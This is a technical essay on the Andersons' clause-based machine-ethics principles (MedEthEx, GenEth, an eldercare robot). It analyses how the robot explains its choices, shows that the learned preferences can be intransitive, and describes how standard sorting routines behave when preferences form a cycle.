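A sorted list of actions shows what the robot will do but not why. Liao and colleagues write that the existing robot could not explain its actions because its software left the connections between perceptions, duty values, clauses and training cases implicit. They propose recording which clause supports each preference. One version of their proposal, based on formal argumentation, uses those clauses to explain why the robot accepts one action and rejects the others.

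The explanation for rejecting the "charge" action cites the "warn" action and clause 7. In this situation, preventing harm to the patient matters more than keeping the robot ready, even though warning intrudes on the patient's autonomy. Both actions score −1 on good, so the explanation omits that duty.

They explain the choice of warn similarly, saying that its contribution to preventing harm outweighs its violations of good and autonomy. This explains well why the robot didn't charge its battery, but not why it didn't notify the overseer. Notify prevents just as much harm, and warn ranks above it only because warn respects autonomy more. A useful explanation therefore has to name the alternative that the chosen action is being compared with.

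Which clause the explanation cites also matters. Clause 3 gives the actual advantage of warn over notify, a lead on autonomy. Clause 5 shows only that warn isn't worse in any way that counts, which would also be true if the two actions were identical. Charge beats engage through clause 5 alone, so the explanation has to add that engage fails clause 5 when the comparison is reversed, because it is two degrees worse on readiness. If it were only one degree worse, the actions would tie. A strict preference always requires every clause to fail in the reverse comparison, and naming the deciding clause doesn't show that they do.

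In their 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson also suggest tracing a deciding clause back to the cases that produced it and using them to justify the action by analogy. In MedEthEx, for example, clause 4 comes from the case of a patient who refused surgery for a facial growth. If the system used that clause to recommend trying again to change another patient's mind, it could cite the earlier case, and a doctor could judge whether the two were alike. GenEth has a tool for this, described in *GENETH*, that can display every case for which a clause returns true.

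The analogy is only as good as the resemblance between the cases. A clause can cover pairs that are very unlike its training case, as MedEthEx's clause 2 does when it favours an action that is worse on all three duties. For the eldercare robot, Liao and colleagues leave the link between clauses and training cases to future work, so their explanations give the clause but not the training case behind it.

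### From "supersedes all others" to a sorted list

MedEthEx used a stricter rule for choosing. Anderson and colleagues describe a procedure that outputs an action if it supersedes all the others, and otherwise outputs nothing. Giving no answer was acceptable because MedEthEx was only an advisor, and they expected an ethical advisor to leave difficult decisions to its human user.

A sorting routine always puts some action first. In the six-action example, sorting and the 2006 test would both choose warn, because it beats all five alternatives. The two methods give different results when the principle doesn't determine which of the leading actions is preferable, or when the preferences form a cycle. MedEthEx's procedure would then find no action that supersedes all the others, but a sorting robot would still act.

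The later papers address ties explicitly. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson divide the actions into groups of equal preference and let the system choose any action from the top group. Liao and colleagues count an action as a solution if some ordering consistent with the principle puts it first, so a situation can have several solutions. Both approaches assume that the actions can be ordered consistently with the principle's verdicts.

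A default makes sense for a robot because it can't stop acting while it waits for an answer. Even returning to its waiting position is one of the six actions being ranked. But the 2015 paper also holds that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus, and a sorting routine always produces a ranking. The robot could restore the older safeguard by comparing the top-ranked action with each of the other five in both directions, which takes ten calls to the principle. If that action didn't beat all five, the robot could ask its overseer.

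The principle only compares actions with each other, so the action it ranks first may still be unacceptable. If all six actions were seriously wrong, the sort would still put one of them first, and the robot would perform it. Anderson and Anderson consider it an advantage that the principle selects the best action instead of just ruling out bad ones, since this can lead a robot to help someone as well as to avoid harming them.

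### Simulation and the physical robot

The 2010 prototype had a much narrower task. The Andersons explained in Scientific American that it used its principle to determine how often to remind a patient to take a medication. According to their 2015 paper, an overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could result from missing it, the hours until that harm would occur, the greatest expected benefit, and the hours until that benefit would be lost. The robot used this information to raise or lower the duty values of its actions as time passed.

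*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* shows, both in simulation and on a physical robot, that the complete loop can control a machine, but a working loop could still rank the actions badly.

The 2015 paper describes a more ambitious scenario, imagined for the near future, in which the robot EthEl works in an assisted living facility. EthEl leaves its charger to visit residents, interrupts its rounds to fetch a nurse for someone in distress, and sorts its actions again whenever it receives a new task. When a resident puts off taking a medication, EthEl first accepts the delay, then reminds the resident again, and finally tells a nurse.

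The Ethical Turing Test didn't check this robot's choices either, because it didn't involve the ten-clause principle or the decision tree. The six-action ranking is a worked calculation, and Liao and colleagues don't report asking ethicists to rank the same actions.

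## When the learned principle is transitive

The eldercare robot's published ranking agrees with all fifteen pairwise comparisons, but a ranking for other duty values could disagree with some of its comparisons. Only a property of the principle itself could guarantee agreement in every situation.

The Andersons' papers don't establish that a learned principle is transitive. Anderson and colleagues left open whether it is. *GENETH* asserts that it is, while *GenEth* claims only that a principle can be used to define a transitive relation. None of these papers gives a proof or states a condition that a principle must meet to be transitive.

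The weaker wording is true, but only because one can build a transitive relation from any relation. One way is to count a as at least as good as b whenever a chain of true verdicts leads from a to b. With MedEthEx's principle, this new relation would tie the worst possible action with the best, making the ranking useless. Clause 2 makes p true even when the first action is one degree worse on all three duties, so four such steps lead from an action that scores −2 on every duty to one that scores 2 on every duty.

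### A test on the clauses

Whether the principle itself is transitive depends only on its clauses. The differentials between a and c are the sum of those between a and b and those between b and c. So p is transitive if adding two lists of differentials that each meet a clause always gives a list that meets some clause. The lowest differentials that meet a clause are its own bounds, which gives a simple test:

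1. Take two clauses, or the same clause twice.
2. Add their bounds duty by duty. If either clause sets no limit on a duty, the sum has no limit there.
3. Check whether the sum meets some clause. Where that clause sets a bound, the sum must have one that is at least as high.
4. Repeat for every pair of clauses.

The principle is transitive if every sum of two clauses' lower bounds satisfies some clause. Suppose a beats b through one clause and b beats c through another. The differentials between a and c are the differentials between a and b plus those between b and c, so they are at least the sum of the two clauses' lower bounds. They therefore satisfy whichever clause that sum satisfies, and a beats c.

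If a sum fails and the duty scales are long enough, the principle is not transitive. Three actions give a counterexample when their differentials equal the bounds, or are very low where a clause sets no bound. A short scale may not include those values, so a failed sum needs to be confirmed with actual duty vectors, but a passing sum does not.

With one duty and one clause, the test depends only on the sign of the bound. A bound of 1 passes because 1 + 1 is at least 1, while a bound of −1 fails because −1 + (−1) is −2, which is less than −1. The principle that GenEth learns from its first driving case requires an autonomy differential of at least −1, so it is not transitive.

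The same thing happens in larger principles. A clause that tolerates a small loss on some duty tolerates it again in the next comparison, and the losses add up along a chain. MedEthEx's four clauses are:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | – | −2 |
| 4 | – | 3 | −2 |

Clause 3 added to itself gives at least 2 on nonmaleficence, no limit on beneficence and at least −4 on autonomy. No clause allows a loss of four degrees on autonomy, so the sum fails. The only sum that passes is clause 1 added to itself.

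| Principle | Sums to check | Sums that pass | Can strict preferences form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | 10 | 1 | yes |
| Driving | 15 | 3 | no |
| Eldercare | 55 | 8 | yes |

Failing the test isn't always serious. The driving principle fails only because its ties aren't transitive, and its strict preferences can't form a cycle. If it strictly prefers a to b, then b can't lead on lane, collisions or harm, because a lead of one degree on any of these would make p(b, a) true. Gains and losses on each duty cancel out around a cycle, so all the actions in it must be equal on these three duties. They must also be equal on the speed limit, because when harm is equal, a lead on the speed limit satisfies clause 4. That leaves only autonomy, and preferences based on a single duty can't form a cycle.

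Whether a principle produces a cycle can also depend on the length of a scale. In *GENETH*, the finished principle for medication reminders prefers an action that leads by at least three degrees on benefit, regardless of autonomy. It also prefers an action that leads by two degrees on autonomy and trails by two on benefit. Autonomy runs from −1 to 1 in that example, which is too short for a cycle of strict preferences. But GenEth routinely widens scales to resolve contradictions. If a later case widened autonomy to between −2 and 2 and left the clauses unchanged, three actions with benefit and autonomy scores of (−2, 2), (0, 0) and (2, −2) would form a cycle. The first would beat the second, the second would beat the third, and the third would beat the first because it leads by four degrees on benefit.

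### Three actions that MedEthEx ranks in a circle

MedEthEx's cycle needs only three actions. In the antibiotic case, trying again (T) scores (2, 2, −1) on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and accepting the refusal (A) scores (−2, −2, 2). Suppose a compromise (M) scores (0, 0, 1). M might be accepting the refusal for now and asking someone the patient trusts to talk to him later.

| Comparison | Differentials | Clauses met | Clauses met in reverse |
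|---|---|---|---|
| T over M | (2, 2, −2) | 3 | none |
| M over A | (2, 2, −1) | 2, 3 | none |
| A over T | (−4, −4, 3) | 1 | none |

None of the reverse comparisons satisfies any clause. M against T gives (−2, −2, 2) and A against M gives (−2, −2, 1). Both fall short of the 3 that clause 1 requires on autonomy, and both are too low on nonmaleficence or beneficence for the other clauses. T against A gives (4, 4, −3), and no clause allows a loss of three degrees on autonomy. So T is strictly preferred to M, M to A, and A to T.

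Different bounds would not have prevented this. The differentials between T and M are those of training case 3, where the ethicist wanted the doctor to try again with the cancer patient. The differentials between A and T are those of training case 1, the antibiotic refusal. M's differentials over A match T's over M on the first two duties and are one degree higher on autonomy. Any rule will therefore produce the cycle if it reproduces these two verdicts, depends only on differentials, and never counts doing better on a duty against an action.

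Anderson and colleagues wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with expert intuition. A complete theory, in their sense, says how to act in any dilemma. MedEthEx's procedure does not do this here, because no action supersedes the other two. Anderson and colleagues also valued their logical format because a program can use it to confirm automatically that a principle is consistent. But they count a principle as consistent if it covers no negative case, and every negative case is a pair of actions. The check therefore does not detect the cycle, which contradicts no verdict on a pair.

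### How much the example depends on the scores

The original dilemma had only two actions, and its scores were not designed for a third. A beneficence score of −2, for example, means that "the other action" would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly. With three actions, it isn't clear which one "the other action" refers to.

The autonomy scores are a bigger problem because they partly describe the patient. A's score of 2 implies that the patient's decision is fully autonomous, but M's score of 1 implies that it isn't, so A and M can't both be options for the same patient.

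If the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, an ethicist might well prefer the compromise to trying again. That would reverse the comparison of T with M and remove the cycle, so the example is poor evidence that ethicists have cyclic preferences. The cycle comes from the encoding, because once the program has subtracted one duty vector from the other, a loss of two degrees on autonomy is encoded the same way whether the patient being pressed is deluded or clear-headed.

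That is still a problem for a machine that applies learned clauses to new actions. GenEth treats respect for autonomy as a feature with degrees, and on that reading a compromise can score 1 when an acceptance scores 2.

### Ties, missing verdicts and cycles in the eldercare robot

The eldercare principle was meant for more than two actions from the start. Its mildest failure of transitivity concerns readiness. Suppose three actions score 0, 1 and 2 on readiness and are equal on everything else. Clause 5 allows the first action in a pair to be one degree worse, so actions one degree apart tie, but the action scoring 2 is strictly preferred to the action scoring 0.

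The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce described this structure in 1956 and called it a semiorder. His example was a row of 401 cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last. A drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart but prefers one end of the row to the other. A semiorder has no cycles of strict preference, so some action is always unbeaten. But a robot that treated each tie as permission to give up one more degree of readiness could end up with an action that the principle ranks strictly below the one it started from.

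The principle also gives no preference for some pairs of actions. Suppose one action is two degrees better on good and the other is one degree better on autonomy. The first action fails clause 4, which requires a lead on good but allows no loss of autonomy. The second fails clause 3, which requires a lead on autonomy but allows a loss of only one degree on good. No other clause applies, so p is false in both directions.

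Transitivity can also fail when the principle gives no verdict on a pair of actions. For example, suppose three actions x, y and z score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1) on good and autonomy, and 0 on every other duty. Clause 3 makes x strictly preferred to y, and y strictly preferred to z. But x and z differ by two degrees on each of the two duties, and p is false in both directions.

In this example, the argumentation method that Liao and colleagues propose for explanations also accepts an action that is not a solution. The only ordering consistent with the principle is x, y, z, so x is the only solution in their sense. In their method, each preference supplies an argument against the less preferred action, and that argument fails if the preferred action is itself defeated. The only argument against z comes from y, and x defeats y, so the method accepts z as well as x. Yet Liao and colleagues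 state that justified actions correspond to solutions. Their proof for situations with a single solution assumes that the solution is preferable to every other action, but here x is not preferable to z.

The principle can also produce a strict cycle. Consider three actions with these scores on harm, autonomy and mobility, and 0 on the other duties:

| Action | Harm | Autonomy | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
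| x | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Clause 10 makes x preferable to y, because x is one degree better on harm and only one degree worse on mobility. The reverse comparison fails, because a one-degree lead on mobility satisfies clause 2 only if the action is no worse on autonomy. The differentials between y and z are the same, so y is strictly preferred to z. But z leads x by two degrees on mobility, which satisfies clause 1 however much worse z is on harm and autonomy. x trails z by too much on mobility to meet any clause, so z is strictly preferred to x.

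All six actions score 0 on mobility in the published situation, so this cycle may seem remote. Another one needs only readiness and good:

| Comparison | Readiness differential | Good differential | Clause met |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) over (0, 0) | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 0) over (2, −1) | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| (2, −1) over (−2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 9 |

None of these comparisons satisfies any clause when reversed. Clause 9 requires a lead of three degrees on readiness, and reversing either of the first two comparisons gives a lead of only two. Reversing the last comparison gives a loss of four degrees, which is more than clause 4 allows.

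This is close to the low-battery situation that Liao and colleagues describe, in which charge scores 2 on readiness and −1 on good, seek task scores −1 and 1, and the two tie. If seek task scored −2 on readiness, as remind and engage do, charge would be strictly preferred to it. Any third action that scored 0 on both duties and matched charge and seek task on the other duties would then complete the cycle. The cycle would not affect the robot's choice, since warn and notify would still beat charge and seek task on harm. If warn and notify were unavailable, however, each of the three actions in the cycle would lose to another.

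### Why the failure of weights leads to cycles

The simplest way to guarantee a ranking is to give each duty a fixed weight and rank actions by the weighted sum of their duty scores. Anderson and Anderson write that the team had formally proved that such linear weights can't capture the relationships between duties, and give this as a reason for learning clauses instead.

The four MedEthEx cases are enough for a proof. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The weighted total of each case's differentials has to be positive, which means:

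- Case 1, antibiotic: 3a > 4(n + b)
- Case 2, virus symptoms: a > b
- Case 3, chemotherapy: n + b > a
- Case 4, facial growth: 2b > a

Cases 1 and 3 together give 3a > 4a, so a must be negative. A negative a would be unacceptable because it would count respect for autonomy against an action. Cases 2 and 4 also rule it out, because if a is negative and b is smaller than a, then 2b is smaller than a, which contradicts case 4.

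A theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873 connects this result to cycles. Applied to a finite list of differentials in whole numbers, it says that exactly one of two things is true. Either some set of weights gives every item on the list a positive total, or it is possible to take some items, with repeats if necessary, and add them up to exactly zero. Since no weights fit the training cases, some combination of them must add up to zero:

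| Cases | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × case 1 | −8 | −8 | 6 |
| 2 × case 2 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 4 × case 3 | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| 1 × case 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each case represents a step from one action to another that the ethicist considers worse. The combination has nine steps, and because they add up to zero, the last one leads back to the first action. It is even possible to arrange them so that every score stays between −2 and 2:

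| Action | Duty vector | Beats the next action through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, −2, 2) | case 1 |
| 2 | (2, 2, −1) | case 4 |
| 3 | (2, −2, 1) | case 2 |
| 4 | (2, 0, −1) | case 3 |
| 5 | (0, −2, 1) | case 2 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | case 3 |
| 7 | (−2, −2, 1) | case 1 |
| 8 | (2, 2, −2) | case 3 |
| 9 | (0, 0, 0) | case 3, which leads back to action 1 |

Every step has exactly the differentials of a training case, so any rule that uses only differentials and reproduces the four verdicts must contain this cycle. This holds whatever bounds the rule uses and whether or not it was learned by inductive logic programming. The Andersons chose clauses because no weights could fit the verdicts. The lack of such weights also makes a cycle unavoidable for any rule based on differentials once enough actions are available.

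A robot is unlikely to face these nine actions together. The cycle of T, M and A is shorter because it also depends on assuming that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. Case 1 plus twice case 3 gives (0, 0, −1), and the extra degree of autonomy that M gains in its comparison with A brings the sum to zero.

A rule that squares each differential, keeps its sign, and adds up the results makes large differences count for more than their share, but it can be intransitive. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky, covers rules of this kind, which convert the difference on each dimension into points and add the points. Tversky proved that with three or more dimensions on continuous scales, such a rule is transitive only if the points are proportional to the differences, which means the weights are linear.

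For instance, the squaring rule produces a cycle among (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0), the three actions used earlier to show what training can miss. In each comparison, the preferred action leads by two degrees on one duty and trails by one on each of the other two, so it wins by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 points.

### Repairing the principle

The most direct fix is to use linear weights anyway and accept some wrong verdicts. Weights of 2 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy fit cases 2, 3 and 4. But in case 1, trying again scores 7 points higher than accepting the patient's refusal, even though that refusal is fully his own. Other weights can get case 1 right and case 3 wrong, but they must give nonmaleficence less than half the weight of beneficence. That would reverse the finding that harm matters more than lost benefit, which Anderson and colleagues took as support for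 Ross.

Another option is strict priority, which compares actions on the most important duty and moves to the next duty only if the actions are equal on the first. This is transitive, but it conflicts with Ross's idea that no duty always outweighs the others. Liao and colleagues also hold that the most important duty depends on the context. Strict priority also fits the cases badly, since each of the six possible orderings of the three duties gets exactly two of the four MedEthEx cases right.

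On unlimited whole-number scales, a total and transitive rule that uses only differentials must compare weighted sums, with further weighted sums to break ties. This is a standard result about ordered groups. Strict priority is the special case in which each sum contains a single duty. So fitting all four verdicts requires changing either the scores or how the rule uses them.

A rule that gives each action its own score is always transitive, because it compares numbers. It can still treat some degrees of a duty as more important than others. In MedEthEx, the step from 1 to 2 on autonomy separates a compromised decision from a fully autonomous one, which matters far more than one degree suggests. Suppose accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 8 on autonomy instead of 2, and the weights are 4 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy. The right action then has the higher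 total in all four training cases, and the totals agree with MedEthEx's principle in all 18 cases of the original dilemma. The cycle also disappears, because A gets 12 points, T gets 9 and M gets 3.

So the proof against linear weights is valid only for the original scores. Changing the scores creates another problem, because the 18 cases show only that the new score must be above 7. A hypothetical compromise that scores (2, 2, 1), for a total of 15 points, beats A if a fully autonomous refusal scores 8. If the refusal scores 10, A has 18 points and the compromise loses. The verdicts on the original pairs don't determine which score is right.

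Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, raise a related objection to numerical scores for autonomy. They imagine a company that arranges for a manager to be falsely convicted of fraud to satisfy the media and boost its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the total, but only −2 if there were a single shareholder. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people benefit.

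This is a good objection to adding up scores, but it is weaker against the Andersons' clauses, which don't add duties together. For instance, MedEthEx's first clause favours an action that leads by three degrees on autonomy, however much benefit is lost. Clauses can therefore protect a person in a way that weighted totals can't, and replacing them with totals to get rid of cycles would give up that protection. Giving autonomy strict priority would keep the protection, but would also forbid the doctor from trying again with the cancer patient.

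GenEth could instead keep its clauses and learn from sets of three actions. An ethicist would rank the actions in each set, and the program would turn the ranking into three positive cases. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the principle would have no cycles on any set used in training. If the ethicist placed M above T when ranking T, M and A for a patient whose refusal was fully autonomous, the program would also detect a contradiction with case 3 and prompt for a new feature.

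The obvious feature, whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous, has to describe the actions, for example as the degree to which each one overrides a fully autonomous decision. If the ethicist entered it as a fact about the patient, it would have the same value for every action, and the subtraction would cancel it. When the feature describes the actions, trying again would score worse on this duty than the compromise, while all the actions in case 3 would score 0, so the two comparisons would no longer look the same.

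Training can't cover every set of three actions, because seven duties with five possible values each give 78,125 duty vectors and about 80 trillion sets of three. Testing the clauses avoids enumerating these sets, but it rejects harmless principles, such as the driving principle, along with dangerous ones.

The eldercare robot allows an easier check. Its decision tree takes ten true-or-false perceptions, so the robot can face at most 1,024 combinations, each with six duty vectors. Comparing all fifteen pairs in both directions takes 30 calls to the principle per combination, or 30,720 in total. Before the robot is switched on, a computer could run these comparisons and list every situation with a cycle or a missing verdict. An ethicist could then decide what the robot should do in each. Adding a perception would double the number of combinations, so the check suits a robot with few perceptions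 better than one in open-ended surroundings.

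## What a sorting routine returns when preferences form a cycle

A robot may encounter a situation that nobody checked in advance, in which its principle's preferences among three actions form a cycle. Its sorting routine will usually still return a list, but the top action will depend on the routine and the order in which it received the actions.

### What sorting routines require of a comparison function

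Programmers usually call a sorting routine from their language's standard library and supply the comparison function. The library's documentation states the conditions this function must meet.

*Sorting and related operations*, a part of the draft standard for the language C++, requires a "strict weak ordering". The comparison function comp(a, b) returns true if a belongs before b, and it has to satisfy three conditions:

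- comp(x, x) is false for every item x.
- If comp(a, b) and comp(b, c) are true, comp(a, c) is true.
- Call two items equivalent if comp is false in both directions. If a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c.

A function that meets all three divides the items into ranked groups of equals, just as a total and transitive principle does.

The Andersons' principles fail the condition on comp(x, x). The MedEthEx, driving and eldercare principles each have a clause with no lower bound above 0. When an action is compared with itself, every differential is 0, so it meets that clause and p(x, x) is true.

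The programmer can easily repair this by defining comp(a, b) as "p(a, b) and not p(b, a)", which is true only if a is strictly preferred to b, so it is never true when an action is compared with itself. The repair also changes how the sort orders ties. For example, charge and seek task tie when the eldercare robot's battery is low. An insertion sort that uses p directly moves a new action ahead of any action it ties with, so the later of the two ends up in front. With comp, the new action stays behind the earlier one.

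The other two conditions can still fail, the one on comp(a, c) when preferences form a cycle and the one on equivalence when ties aren't transitive. The repaired function also returns false in both directions whether two actions tie or the principle gives no verdict on them, so the routine can't distinguish these cases.

Java's comparison functions return a negative number, zero or a positive number. According to the Android Developers reference, swapping the two items must reverse the sign, and the relation must be transitive. Two items that compare as equal must also give the same result against every third item. These rules exclude the same cycles and intransitive ties as the C++ conditions.

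### What happens when the function breaks the rules

In C++, if the comparison function comp doesn't induce a strict weak ordering, the program has undefined behaviour, which means the standard puts no limit on what it does. Savin (2015) pointed out to the C++ standards committee that its text didn't specify the consequences of such a failure. The committee resolved the issue for the 2017 version, and the text now states the ordering as a requirement.

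Java sometimes reports the problem. *JDK 8058109*, an entry in the bug database of Java's open-source project, OpenJDK, explains that version 7 replaced the old sorting routine, which silently ignored inconsistent comparisons, with Timsort. Timsort may stop with the error "Comparison method violates its general contract!" if it detects that a comparison contradicts an earlier one. Cay Horstmann's *Tidbits #2 from JCrete 2022* (2022) provokes the error in Java 8 with a list that mixes two kinds of date object. His program sorts and reshuffles the list up to 200 times, which gives the routine many different orders in which it might detect the contradiction.

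Sorting a robot's six actions would never trigger this error. OpenJDK's error report *JDK 8055750* shows that the error arises while Timsort merges two sorted stretches of a list, and Timsort doesn't merge when a list has fewer than 32 items. It uses a form of insertion sort, which doesn't include the check that raises the error.

Anderson and Anderson developed GenEth in Allegro Common Lisp, so the rules for Common Lisp are the most relevant to their work. The Common Lisp HyperSpec's *Function SORT, STABLE-SORT* guarantees that sorting always finishes and never loses an item, even if the comparison function is inconsistent. With an inconsistent function, though, the items end up "scrambled in some unpredictable way". Franz Inc., the maker of Allegro, repeats the passage in its documentation. For a robot this is safer than a crash, but nothing marks the list as scrambled, and the robot performs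 the action at the top.

### Sorting a three-way cycle in every order

Anyone can work out by hand what a known routine returns for a short list, so "unpredictable" is too strong. Under MedEthEx's clauses, trying again (T) is strictly preferable to a compromise (M), the compromise to accepting the patient's refusal (A), and accepting to trying again. The routine can receive these three actions in six orders.

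The table shows what insertion sort returns for each order, along with the result of a simpler method. This method makes a single pass, keeping the best action so far and replacing it whenever the next action is preferred. A robot that performs only one action doesn't need the rest of the ranking, so a programmer might reasonably use the single pass to save time.

| Input order | Pairs the sort compares | Sorted list | Single pass returns |
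|---|---|---|---|
| T, M, A | M and T, A and M | T, M, A | A |
| T, A, M | A and T, M and T | A, T, M | M |
| M, T, A | T and M, A and M | T, M, A | A |
| M, A, T | A and M, T and A | M, A, T | T |
| A, T, M | T and A, M and T | A, T, M | M |
| A, M, T | M and A, T and A | M, A, T | T |

Each action comes first in two of the six sorted lists, so the input order alone determines whether the doctor is told to press the patient again or to respect the refusal.

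Across the six input orders, the single pass also returns each action twice, but it never returns the action the sort ranks first. For the input T, M, A, the sort ranks T first. The pass starts with T, keeps it against M, then replaces it with A. In all six orders, the pass returns the last action in the input, which the sort ranks last.

After comparing the first two actions, the pass and the sort each have a winner and a loser. In a three-way cycle, the remaining action always beats the winner and loses to the loser. The pass compares the remaining action with the winner, so the remaining action becomes the new winner. The sort compares it with the loser, which is at the back of the list, so the remaining action stays last and the sort stops.

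Qualys' *Out-of-bounds read & write in the glibc's qsort()* (2024) describes a security flaw with a similar cause in glibc, the C library on most Linux systems. One of glibc's sorting routines ended with an insertion sort. To avoid checking for the front of the list at every step, the routine first made a single pass to find an item that belonged before the others and moved it to the front. With a nontransitive comparison function, a later item could belong before that one, and the routine then read and overwrote memory outside the list. The flaw dated back to at least 1992. Glibc's security team had already corrected it in the development version, but blamed any program that supplied such a function, since the C standard leaves the result undefined.

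Sorting six actions would not have triggered the flaw, because glibc used that routine only when it lacked the memory for another method. Qualys' example of a nontransitive function compares two whole numbers by subtracting them, which gives the wrong sign when the result is too large to store. A programmer can fix that bug. A function that returns MedEthEx's verdicts on T, M and A is also nontransitive, but it has no such bug, because it correctly computes what the learned clauses imply.

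### Ties can also put the wrong action first

A sort can go wrong even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example, three actions score 0, 1 and 2 on readiness. Actions with neighbouring scores tie, but the action that scores 2 is strictly preferred to the one that scores 0. Suppose the sort uses the repaired comparison function.

If the actions arrive with scores in the order 0, 1, 2, the sort leaves 1 behind 0 and 2 behind 1 because each pair ties. The action scoring 0 comes first, although the principle strictly prefers the action scoring 2, because the sort never compares those two. Over all six input orders, the action scoring 2 comes first three times, the action scoring 1 twice and the action scoring 0 once.

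If ties were transitive, input order would still decide which member of the top group came first, but this would be harmless because the principle counts all members of that group as equally good. Because ties are not transitive here, input order can put a strictly worse action at the top.

The single pass avoids this mistake because it compares 2 with 0 directly and returns 2. If strict preferences are transitive, a single pass always returns an unbeaten action, even when ties are intransitive. To see why, suppose the pass returned r even though some action x was strictly preferred to r. If x came after r, it would have replaced r. If x came before r and was the best so far at some point, a chain of replacements leads from x to r, so r is strictly preferred to x, which contradicts the assumption. If x came before r but failed to replace b, the best action so far, then a chain of replacements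 leads from b to r, so r is strictly preferred to b. By transitivity x is also strictly preferred to b, so it would have replaced b.

So the single pass is the better choice for a principle like the driving one, whose ties are intransitive, as long as its strict preferences are transitive.

### Rédei's theorem

A list built from cyclic preferences is hard to recognise because each action in it can be preferred to the next. In 1934 László Rédei proved that if every two players in a tournament meet once and no game is drawn, the players can be lined up so that each has beaten the next. Likewise, if the principle gives a strict verdict on every pair of actions, the actions can be listed in at least one order where each is strictly preferred to the next.

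Bang-Jensen (2006), in *Hamiltonian paths in tournaments*, proves this by building the list one item at a time:

1. A single action is already such a list.
2. Given a list in which each action is preferred to the next, take a new action v. Compare it with the last action, then with the one before that, and so on, until some action is preferred to v.
3. Put v directly behind that action. If another action now follows v, v has just beaten it, so each action is still preferred to the next.
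4. If no action is preferred to v, put v at the front. It has beaten the action that was there.

Repeating these steps until no actions remain gives the required list. These are the steps of insertion sort, so insertion sort returns such a list from any input order, even if the preferences contain a cycle. Bang-Jensen shows that merge sort does too. Merge sort splits the items into halves, sorts each half, and combines them by repeatedly comparing their front items.

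Rédei also proved that the number of such lists is always odd. Schweser, Stiebitz and Toft (2025), in *The Tournament Theorem of Rédei revisited*, derive this from a stronger theorem in Rédei's paper, which implies that reversing a single verdict never changes the number from odd to even. Transitive preferences allow exactly one list, and reversing verdicts one at a time can turn them into any other set of strict preferences, so the number stays odd. A cycle allows more than one list, so it allows at least three. The three sorted lists in the table are the only ones for T, M and A.

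An explanation that cites the clause behind each preference can leave out the cycle. For the list T, M, A, a system could correctly cite a clause for each adjacent pair. But A is strictly preferred to T, and an explanation that covers only adjacent pairs omits that comparison.

The C++ standard defines a sorted list more strictly, requiring that no item belong before any earlier item, whether or not the two are adjacent. No arrangement of T, M and A meets this definition. When preferences are transitive, checking neighbours is enough, so the difference rarely matters in ordinary software.

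In the kind of list Rédei's theorem describes, each action is preferred to the next. If one action is strictly preferred to all the others, it must come first because no other action can precede it, so a cycle among the rest can't affect what the robot does.

The theorem doesn't apply if some pairs have ties or missing verdicts. Insertion sort then guarantees only that no action is strictly preferred to the one just before it. The list 0, 1, 2 in the readiness example meets that condition even though the worst action is at the top.

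### Finding the cycle

The number of comparisons shows how many of the 15 pairs a sort leaves untested:

| Method | Comparisons for six actions | Pairs left untested |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15 | 0 |
| Insertion sort | 5 to 15 | 0 to 10 |
| Merge sort | 7 to 11 | 4 to 8 |
| Single pass | 5 | 10 |

The maximum for merge sort is three comparisons to sort each of the two groups of three, plus five to merge them.

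Making more comparisons doesn't help insertion sort detect a cycle. Whenever it compares two actions, it puts the preferred one ahead, and nothing it does later changes their relative order. The final list therefore agrees with every comparison made. If the preferences contain a cycle, no list can agree with all of them, so the sort must have skipped at least one pair that the list ranks in the opposite order to the preference. In the T, M, A example, it never compares the first and last actions in its final list. The same reasoning applies to merge sort.

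Finding cycles reliably requires all 30 calls to the principle, one for each pair in each direction. If every pair has a strict verdict, the program can count how many other actions each one beats. The preferences are free of cycles exactly when the counts are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The action with five wins beats all the others, the action with four beats all but that one, and so on. The published eldercare ranking has these counts, from warn with five to remind with none. In the cycle of T, M and A, each action has one win.

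If there are ties or missing verdicts, a different procedure works:

1. Find an action that no remaining action is strictly preferred to.
2. Add it to the end of the list and remove it from the remaining actions.
3. Repeat until no actions remain or every remaining action is beaten by another.

If the procedure gets stuck, the preferences contain a cycle. Each remaining action is then beaten by another remaining action, so we can keep moving from an action to one that beats it. Since there are only finitely many actions, this path must eventually return to one it has already visited. If the procedure doesn't get stuck, it produces a list in which no action is strictly preferred to any earlier one, so it would never put 0 ahead of 2 in the readiness example.

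Making 30 calls to a principle with ten clauses and seven duties, ten times a second, takes at most 21,000 whole-number comparisons per second, which is a trivial load for a computer. OpenJDK similarly advises programmers who run into Timsort's error to test the comparison function separately, immediately before the sort.

### What randomised quicksort guarantees

For long lists, checking every pair can be too slow, and researchers have studied how badly a sort can go wrong when preferences are inconsistent. The best-known results concern quicksort, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1961. The randomised version works as follows:

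1. Choose one item at random, called the pivot.
2. Put every item that is preferred to the pivot in front of it, and every other item behind it.
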